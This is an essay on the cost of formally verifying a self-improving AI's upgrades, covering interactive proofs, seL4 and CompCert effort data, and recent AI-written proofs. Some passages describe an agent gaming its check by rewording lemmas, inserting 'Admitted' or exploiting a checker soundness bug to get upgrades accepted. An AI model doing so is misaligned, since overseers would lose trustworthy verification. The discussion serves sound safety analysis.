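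Proofs about finite systems can be impractically long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to prove that every colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue gives the same colour to all three numbers in some equation a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A proof's length also depends on what kind of reasoning is allowed. Counting is enough to show that eleven pigeons don't fit into ten holes with one pigeon in each. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that with resolution, the form of reasoning behind CDCL, the number of steps needed to prove this grows exponentially with the number of holes. If the checker accepts counting arguments, the proof needs far fewer steps. Most theorists expect every proof system to have true statements of this general sort without short proofs, but nobody has proved it.

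A certificate is also useless without a precise claim. A proof checker can check a proof that a system's new routine returns an ordered list, but it can't check a claim as imprecise as "the new version has better scientific judgement".

### Questioning a stronger prover

A verifier that asks questions and flips coins can check far more than one that only reads a proof. The class IP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a polynomial-time verifier can confirm by questioning a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

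A small puzzle from Dias and Lima's *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) is enough to show the main idea. There are three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Let a, b and c be 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off. Then

P(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(b + c − bc)

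equals 1 for the five good settings and 0 for the others. Suppose a prover claims that the total is five.

1. The prover gives the total of P over all settings of b and c, as a formula in a. The true answer is a + 2.
2. The verifier checks that the formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to 5.
3. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 10. The prover must now defend the claim that the total with a = 10 is 12.
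4. They repeat this for b and then for c. The verifier then has a number for every switch and calculates P itself.

A prover who claimed six would need a false formula in the first step, such as 2a + 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks at random from a million numbers, the false line has at most a one in a million chance of giving the right value. If it gives a wrong value, the prover has to defend another false total. The later rounds give the prover a few more chances in a million to escape, and if it doesn't, the verifier catches the lie with its own calculation at the end. With 100 switches, the conversation takes 100 rounds, while trying every setting would take about 10^30 trials. Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE.

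The theorem holds even if the prover is dishonest, and whether or not P equals NP, but the prover must be able to work out the answers, which may take exponential time. The verifier's random numbers must be unpredictable. A prover who knew that a would be 10 could choose a false line that passes through 12 at that point, so an AI shouldn't question a copy that can predict its random numbers. The verifier also needs an explicit formula such as P. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes a result by Adam Bouland and colleagues about computers that can consult a black box, a subroutine whose workings nobody can inspect. With a suitable black box, quantum computers can solve a problem that no such questioning can verify. An AI can read its own code and weights, so this limit is more serious for claims about the outside world.

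### Is checking generally easier than doing?

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks, such as sudoku, take much longer to solve than to check. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify when its answers are objectively right or wrong and can be checked quickly, many at a time, with little noise, and ranked by quality. Preparing an answer key or a set of tests can make a task much easier to check. Wei also notes exceptions, such as an essay whose facts take longer to check than the essay took to write.

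In the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people think checking a solution is easier than finding one because they look only at NP, which theorists define as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

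The two claims are compatible because Wei's law is about tasks that are easy to check, and the task in Wentworth's example isn't. His example is mildly encouraging for a system that writes its own upgrades, because the system can choose a program that comes with an easy proof. It loses that advantage when the upgrade is a set of weights produced by training.

Wei's Instagram example understates how hard checking can be at an upgrade gate. Wei observes that a team needs years to write the site's code, but anyone can quickly check that it works. A few minutes of clicking can show that photos load, but not that the site never reveals a private photo to a stranger, and a gate often requires that second kind of assurance. If Wei's law is right, self-improvement will also go fastest on qualities that are quick to measure, such as speed and test scores, and more slowly on eliminating rare faults.

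### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. The best known method in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps, according to the problem-list entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every setting, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with n.

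In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(C·n·log log n/√log n) steps for some constant C. This running time is "subexponential" because the exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

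Both results have proofs in Lean. Checking a proof doesn't show whether the statement proved is the one people care about, so Szeider examined OpenAI's Lean statement separately in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

Dias and Lima explain one version of OpenAI's method with the same three switches. Both rules mention switch 2, so the algorithm can't count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply. Instead, it adds a variable, T, and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The total over all settings becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. One has three good settings and the other has one, which multiply to 3. The total falls by 2 as T goes from 0 to 1, so going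 back to T = 0 adds 2 and gives 5, the true count. Large puzzles require many values of T, and most of the proof is about limiting the total computation they need.

### What a subexponential algorithm changes for checking

Theorists had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer work as they stand. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) repairs many of them by returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(L^0.99) for formulas of length L. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this hypothesis. Most of the lower bounds the paper lists survive under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

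The speed-up applies to a verification task only if the task has a compact translation into 3-SAT. Suppose a checker compares two circuits that have 64 inputs and 10,000 gates between them. It could try all 2^64 inputs. The standard translation needs a variable for every gate, so the new algorithm would have to divide the exponent by more than 150 to match that exhaustive search. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies a similar obstacle in problems whose solution must be a connected network. A natural translation records a "parent" for each node. This takes about ten variables per node in a network of 1,000 nodes, and the number per node rises with the size of the network, which is enough to cancel the gain. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

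As a direct consequence, if a proof checker needs T steps to accept a proof, a program can now determine whether such a proof exists in time subexponential in T. But the guaranteed time still grows faster than any fixed power of T, so this bound does not help establish the form of the pace condition that assumes the computation required grows as a power of the system's size.

P versus NP remains open. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier on why people believe that P and NP differ. The draft gives more weight to the fact that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would solve all of NP than to the many failed attempts to find one. It notes that the conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, had no comparable support. That conjecture was disproved in October, as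 *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts. This is a reason to be more careful about arguing from a conjecture that self-verification must be slow.

Practical solvers have gained nothing so far. Szeider calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Dias and Lima find that, for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an advantage over trying every setting only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Simpler or better-tuned versions might lower these thresholds, but the thresholds would have to fall enormously to matter in practice, and Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version will ever beat CDCL.

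## What has it cost to prove large software correct?

Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to how much work verification takes in practice. Published labour records from several teams that proved sizeable programs correct are more useful. They give a rough value for a, the exponent in the pace condition that describes how steeply the work of checking grows with the system's size.

### The seL4 kernel

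The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. In July 2009, a team in Australia finished proving that seL4's C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. This implies that every call to the kernel eventually finishes and that no attacker can take it over by overflowing its buffers.

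The team worked from two specifications. An abstract one describes what each kernel operation does, and an executable one, translated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team used Isabelle to prove first that the executable specification conforms to the abstract one, and then that the C code conforms to the executable one. According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), the first proof took about eight person-years and the second about three.

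Most of the eight years went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every operation. One invariant is that any reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected kind. Each invariant has to be checked against each operation, so ten of each make 100 combinations, and twenty of each make 400.

Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. People usually say that proving its 8,500 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, corrects both figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). Tools generated some of the 200,000 lines, and people wrote 165,000. (*Proof Statistics*, a page from Heiser's own research group, Trustworthy Systems, describes all 200,000 as manually written.) About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse.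 That leaves about 11 for the kernel itself, which is still five times the effort of writing it. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

The 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the code that starts the machine and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before work on its proof began in earnest. The proof then exposed another 144, many of them simple typing errors.

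Later proofs took less work because they could build on this one. To show that no program can change data without permission, the team reasoned about the short abstract specification, and the existing theorem carried the result over to the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of the team's estimate for a direct proof about the code. It took another two person-years to extend the guarantee from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. By 2017 the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines for a kernel of about 10,000, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*.

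### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Heiser's 2025 post compares seL4 with other verified systems. CertiKOS is another kernel, SeKVM is a hardened version of the Linux component that runs virtual machines, and Ironclad is a set of secure server applications. People wrote the proofs for seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM step by step with a proof assistant. Ironclad's developers added annotations to their code, and an automatic solver filled in most of the reasoning. The table gives sizes in thousands of lines.

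| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof lines per line of code | Proof lines per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio meaningless because it ignores how much a proof establishes. For a sorting routine, proving only that the output is in order takes a fairly short proof. Proving also that the output contains the same numbers as the input takes a longer one. The code is the same in both cases, so the more useful proof has the worse ratio. By this ratio, verification seems to have become three or four times more efficient since seL4, but seL4 has the longest specification in the table, and its proof is long partly because it establishes more.

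Comparing systems by ratio is also fair only if proofs grow in proportion to code. If proofs grow faster, a larger system will have a worse ratio even when its engineers work just as efficiently.

### Proofs grow with the square of what they prove

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, measured how the length of a proof grows with the size of the statement it proves. They examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other large verification projects in Isabelle, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, and a proof's length by counting its lines, including those in the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on. Within each project, proof length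 grew with the square of statement size, so a statement that depended on twice as many definitions needed about four times as many lines of proof.

Heiser finds this intuitive. The work of proving that some code preserves an invariant depends on how much of the system's state can affect that code and how much other code can change that state. Both grow with the system.

Klein and colleagues combine this with two other patterns from seL4. The length of an operation's specification is roughly proportional to the length of its code, and the labour is roughly proportional to the length of the proof. Together, these patterns suggest that labour grows with the square of the system's size, which would put a at about 2. They caution that the three studies measured somewhat different things, so the combined result is only suggestive.

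CompCert gives some outside support for the link between labour and length. It is a compiler that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. Its proof, written in Rocq (then called Coq), guarantees that the translated program behaves as the original does. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) puts the work at 50,000 lines and four person-years, or 12,500 lines per person-year. The corrected figures for seL4 give 15,000, which is close given that the two projects involved different people, proof assistants and kinds of program.

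The square law has weaker support outside seL4. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an online library of 215 Isabelle proof projects. About 50 fitted it well, and roughly half fitted it poorly or had too little data. The best fits were mainly in software verification, but even among those the coefficient that multiplies the square ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so nobody could use one project's curve to predict the effort another would take.

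The systems in Heiser's table also fit a square law unevenly. The specification of seL4 is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, so a square law predicts a proof 8.3 times as long, and the actual proof is 6.9 times as long. But scaling down from seL4 in the same way predicts a proof of about 13,500 lines for CertiKOS, and the actual proof is 95,000 lines.

Another reason for caution is that Matichuk and colleagues compared small and large statements within finished projects and did not follow one system as it grew. Still, a value near 2 is the best estimate available for a system whose parts all affect one another.

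### What modules save

Engineers usually deal with complexity by dividing a system into modules that are largely independent of each other. Heiser estimates how much this could save. Suppose that verifying a system with a specification of size S costs

V = cS²

for some constant c. Split the system into k equal modules, each with a specification of size S/k. Verifying one module costs c(S/k)², which is V/k². Verifying all k of them costs k times that, or V/k. Ten modules would therefore cut the cost to a tenth.

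Heiser calls this vastly oversimplified. Modules differ in size, their specifications together add up to more than the original specification, and someone must also prove that the modules work correctly together.

As a system grows, the effort needed to prove it correct depends on whether its modules grow too. Suppose a 5,000-line specification in ten modules of 500 lines grows to 50,000 lines. The total effort rises a hundredfold if there are still ten modules, but only tenfold if there are a hundred modules of 500 lines. Keeping modules the same size therefore makes effort grow in proportion to the specification's length rather than its square, apart from the work of proving that the modules fit together. That work stays manageable if each module interacts with only a few others, but if every module can affect every other, effort again grows with the square of the length.

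The difference grows with size. A system a thousand times as large as seL4 would have about 8.5 million lines of code, still fewer than Linux. At seL4's rates, a single proof of the undivided system would take 11 million person-years. If the system were instead a thousand independent modules, each the size of seL4, the proofs would take 11,000 person-years plus the work of joining them. These estimates are extrapolations far beyond the data, but they show why a system's structure may matter more than its size.

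Compilers split naturally into parts that engineers can prove correct separately. CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each converting it from one intermediate language to the next. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, so does the whole series.

Almost every part of the seL4 microkernel is connected to almost every other part, so much of the labour of proving it correct went into invariants about the whole kernel. Heiser jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left" after engineers have taken everything easy out of a kernel. He says the supposedly similar but simpler designs he has seen all gave up generality or speed.

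The one direct comparison of more and less modular systems is weak. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser reports that verification took 1.4 person-years per thousand lines for seL4 and 0.6 for parts of BilbyFS, a more modular file system. But BilbyFS was written in Cogent, a language that generates part of the proof automatically, and the verified parts came to only about 500 lines. If effort grows with the square of size, such small pieces should take less effort per line anyway, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of modularity.

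### Which case does a self-modifying AI resemble?

Some parts of an AI system are easier to verify than others. A sorting routine is easy because the rest of the system relies only on its specification, so a proof about merge sort can ignore everything else. The code that schedules work, manages memory and installs upgrades is more like a microkernel, because everything passes through it. A neural network's weights look harder to verify than either, since almost any weight can influence almost any output, and nobody has a full specification of what the network should do.

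Self-modification can also destroy modularity. If any component can overwrite any other, a proof about a sorting routine is valid only as long as no other component changes the routine's code or data. Modules therefore reduce the work of proof only if something prevents them from overwriting each other.

Microkernels are designed to isolate programs from one another, and a verified microkernel can do this even for programs that nobody has verified. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, ran seL4 on its mission computer, with critical software in some compartments and ordinary Linux systems in others. Klein and colleagues describe a test in which professional attackers started with full control of one Linux system. They could not break out of it or harm the rest of the helicopter's software, although the same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the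 test vehicles.

An AI could use the same arrangement, with a small verified core and a large unverified remainder that could grow without any new proof about the core. The guarantee would be narrower, though, because it would establish that a new component can't tamper with the gate or read data without permission, but not that the component's answers are right.

### What it costs to change verified software

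The effort needed to verify an upgrade to an already verified system depends on how much of the old proof still holds. The seL4 team reruns its proofs automatically after every change to find the parts that no longer work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* reports how much effort it took to repair them in several cases.

| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
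|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | about a week or less |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

For small, local changes, the effort to repair the proof was roughly proportional to the size of the change. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces altered about 12% of the existing Haskell code and increased its size by 37%. Repairing the proof took about 32% of the time already spent on verification. If effort grew exactly with the square of code size, the added code alone would have required 88%, since 1.37² is about 1.88. This is encouraging for a system that grows by upgrades, although it is a single case and the team already had its tools and some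 experience.

The reply permissions required much more proof work for their size. The kernel creates them on the fly and deletes them after one use, whereas the earlier design restricted when the kernel could create or delete any permission. The change broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort. A gate that set the amount of checking by the number of altered lines would have allowed far too little for this upgrade. It would need to identify which invariants an upgrade affects before setting that amount.

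Researchers are also developing proof repair tools, which automatically adapt an old proof when a program or definition changes. They work best when the new version closely corresponds to the old one, as when a programmer renames a function or stores the same data in a different form. They would help little with the change from insertion sort to merge sort, which needs a new argument.

The need to repair proofs can delay improvements to a system. The seL4 developers try out changes in a separate experimental version and move them into the main one only after discussing them with the verification team. In 2014 the fastest unverified version passed a message between programs in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227. The team knew of no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but processor-specific improvements kept changing and often brought only small gains.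 A self-improving system that accepts only proven changes would likewise have to wait for a proof or give up some performance.

Verification also removes some work. Once the proof was complete, the developers no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code, which is normally one of the most common reasons for changing software. In one case, the invariants showed that a 20-line optimisation could be written in one line.

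### Lehman's law of increasing complexity

A program in real-world use tends to become more complex as people change it, unless someone works to keep its complexity steady or reduce it. Manny Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, proposed this as a law in the 1970s.

The law supports the pessimistic view of self-verification because modules save proof effort only if they stay separate. A quick fix that lets one module read another's internal data adds hardly any code, but it can make the two modules' proofs depend on each other. If such fixes build up, the exponent rises from 1 towards 2 while the system's size barely changes.

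But the law has a condition, and the seL4 team met it. Between 2009 and 2017 the kernel grew only from 8,700 to about 10,000 lines of C, while its developers adapted it to more kinds of processor. They had started with a small design, and the work of repairing proofs gave them a reason to reject anything that would complicate it. An AI could do the same, and could also use some of its capacity to simplify its code and prove that the simpler version behaves identically. Whether it would do so depends partly on its gate, because a gate that accepts upgrades for their test scores gives the AI little reason to simplify.

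The verified systems in Heiser's table all have fewer than 9,000 lines of code. They show that engineers can keep a small system provable through years of changes, but there is no comparable record for a system of millions of lines.

### Where verified systems still failed

The proofs seem to have removed most bugs from the code they cover. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers for three years with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their observation that CompCert's middle stages,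 where most optimisation takes place, had none of the bugs they found in those stages of every other compiler.

CompCert can still produce wrong code even if its proof is correct, because the theorem relies on mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, and either could contain an error. Testing has also improved the unverified compilers GCC and Clang. In a later test on a million random programs, neither they nor CompCert produced a detectable error.

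*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. None were in the verified protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, even though the researchers spent more than eight months looking there. Protocol bugs were common in the mature unverified systems they used for comparison.

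Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. One server, built with a framework called Verdi, relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it had arrived. Another system, Chapar, relied on the network never losing or repeating messages, but used one that can do both, so a repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one. The proofs were correct, but they depended on false assumptions.

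Two more bugs were in the specifications or their tests. The remaining three were in the verification tools, and two of those could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs. In a self-improving system, those two bugs would be in the check that each new version must pass.

These bugs occurred in connecting code and specifications that typically totaled a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Their sample is small and consists of research prototypes, but it suggests that testing can focus on a system's boundaries. This remains practical as long as the boundaries grow more slowly than the verified code inside them. Each new tool, network or device that a system connects itself to adds assumptions, and a proof about the system's own code can't establish that they are true.

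## How far has AI cut the cost of proof?

The teams behind seL4 and CompCert produced roughly 12,500 to 15,000 lines of proof per person-year. AI models now write proofs of this kind far faster, often without human help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when the coding agent Claude Code could finish many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. In July 2025, engineers at Category, a blockchain developer, spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every transaction their design accepts can pay its fees. They did it by hand because the agents of the time were not much use. They write in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that they would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work.

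### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest of the new projects started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that passes the input to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries that OSS-Fuzz tests. Anthropic worked with Theorem, which sells formal verification.

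Claude's proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each entry point, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny share of them.

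The guarantee covers only a program with a single thread and a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. It doesn't apply to the same library compiled for the x86 processors in most desktop computers. It also doesn't establish that the library's answers are right. A sorting routine that always returned an empty list would pass, unless the fuzz test itself compared the output with the input. The total of 239 includes only successes, so it can't be read as a success rate. The company is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

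OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the attempts also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude prepared fixes for the bugs. Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published description of the format.

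OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the project, without a breakdown. At the seL4 team's rate, 180 million lines would take 12,000 person-years, but that comparison overstates the AI's advantage because people would have written much shorter proofs. The 600,000-line proof has about 33 lines per instruction. If a line of C compiles to about five instructions, that is roughly 170 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 19 for seL4, whose proof establishes far more than the absence of crashes.

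Other groups have reported comparable results. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which protects old messages even if an attacker later steals the keys. The agents worked directly on the machine code and wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Humans guided the agent that wrote the specification, but the agents that wrote the proofs worked alone. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering everything a complete x86 Linux program does when it runs. Experts guided the models in that project. Zellic sells security services, so its announcement deserves the same caution as Theorem's.

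### A textbook, one statement at a time

These totals show that AI can produce a lot of proof, but not how the work grows as a system gets larger. Theorem's *lf-lean* gives better evidence of that growth because its statements build on one another. AI models translated all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on proving programs correct, from Rocq into Lean, and proved each translation equivalent to the original.

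For each statement, a tool derived the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. The model wrote the Lean version, the tool converted it back into Rocq, and the model then had to prove that the result matched the source. An automatic grader rejected any proof that was invalid, proved a different theorem or relied on extra assumptions, and the model could then try again.

The models completed 1,237 statements, or 97%, on their own. Six very hard statements blocked the remaining 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the others.

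Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 person-years, about 350 times the 15 hours of human labour that the AI version took. Nobody ran the human version, so that factor depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The 15 hours also exclude the work of building the tool, and nearly half of seL4's 20 person-years went into tools and libraries. However, the models' proofs came to about 215,000 lines, which would have taken people 17 person-years at CompCert's rate. A human team would have written fewer lines, but it is not clear that Theorem's estimate is too high.

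The models' failures are better evidence about the pace condition than the speed-up is. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. The obvious approach is to have a model translate a statement together with everything it depends on. Successes became about three times rarer with each additional dependency a model had to solve, which compounds to a factor of nearly 20,000 over nine dependencies. No attempt succeeded with more than nine. Theorem estimates that this approach would have worked for less than 20% of the statements.

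The solution was to give the model the earlier statements, already translated and proved, so that it had to handle only the new one. The proof assistant checks that the pieces fit together exactly. With that change, having 61 dependencies adds little to the difficulty of a statement.

A textbook suits this method unusually well because its authors have already arranged the material in small steps. Even with a textbook, the models struggled with large steps. A statement's length was the best predictor of how much computation it needed, and most statements of 17 lines or more were in the two hardest categories. A self-improving system would have to find the small steps in its own code itself, because no author has laid them out.

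### All the lemmas of Iris

Iris is a framework for proving things about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. It is a much harder target than a textbook, and one lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) set out to have an AI prove all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules.

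Kan and colleagues' system, Aria, gives a general coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time and doesn't restrict how it writes the proof. If Rocq rejects the proof, Aria returns the failed step and what remained to be proved. The agent can make up to thirty attempts. It proved every lemma without expert help. It also proved 217 lemmas about the safety of Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 theorems in a library about formal languages, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. On other collections, the earlier systems that Kan and colleagues list had proved between 12% and 48%.

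Before Aria started, people had written the definitions and the statement of every lemma, in an order that lets each proof use the ones before it. Iris's proofs have also been public for years, so the model may have seen many of them in training. To test whether the method works in another prover, Kan and colleagues had the agent prove 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to the Lean version of Iris. It succeeded, which makes plain recall less likely, although the Rocq originals were available.

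Aria blocks any edit that contains "Admitted", the Rocq command that accepts a lemma without a proof. It also blocks edits that assume the result as an axiom, and checks that the agent has not dropped or reworded a lemma. A gate needs checks like these as well as a proof checker, because an agent under pressure to get a proof accepted could otherwise change what it has to prove.

### Why the checker can stay small

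A proof checker uses a fixed list of rules. One rule, for instance, lets it add "B" once it has accepted "A" and "A implies B". To apply this rule, the checker only has to compare a few expressions. A proof of 180 million lines uses the same rules as a proof of ten lines, only many more times.

People and AI models usually write short commands, such as "prove this by induction", and a larger program expands them into these elementary steps. That program can contain bugs without doing harm, because the checker examines the steps it produces. For the same reason, it is safe to change the model, its prompts and its search strategy. In the Signal project, the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that users have to trust, a ratio of 250 to 1.

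Longer proofs take more computing power and memory to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, describes a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had generated and asked the author to look at. The author's computer quickly ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

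### What still needs trust

The kernel is small, but it can still have bugs. Xena notes that Lean had a soundness bug, which is a bug that lets a checker accept an invalid proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a postmortem on it in August 2026. Such a bug is serious in a checker that gates an AI's upgrades, because anything follows from a contradiction. An AI that could prove one false statement could prove that every upgrade is good, and a system that searches hard for accepted proofs might find the bug without looking for it.

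Independent checkers reduce this risk. Lean can export a finished proof as a list of elementary steps, and other programmers have written their own checkers for these lists. A bad proof would then have to pass all of them. The checkers could still share a fault if their programmers misunderstood the same rule.

No checker can determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove the false version. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because it may have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does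 not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a check that only tested whether the code compiled would have missed this.

The more ideas a theorem's statement involves, the more a person has to read. Lean's main mathematics library helps because people have carefully checked its definitions, but it doesn't yet have every concept. Lean (2026) counts more than 270,000 theorems in it, by over 750 contributors. The company Axiom has announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the fact that the proof goes through the best evidence that they are right.

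Faults can also lie in the software that runs a verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof about zlib did not cover the runtime. Such faults are one reason to prove properties of the finished machine code, as the Anthropic, Signal and Zellic projects do. Leip points out that nobody then has to trust the compiler. The mathematical description of the processor still has to be right.

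Proofs about a copy of a program give a weaker guarantee than proofs about the program itself. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy functions line by line into Lean from CPython, the program that runs most Python code. The agents have covered about 16% of CPython, with 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas. These theorems and lemmas are all about the copies, and the evidence that the copies behave like the originals comes from tests on tens of thousands of inputs and a review by a second agent. The work still led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

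### The exponent and the doubling time

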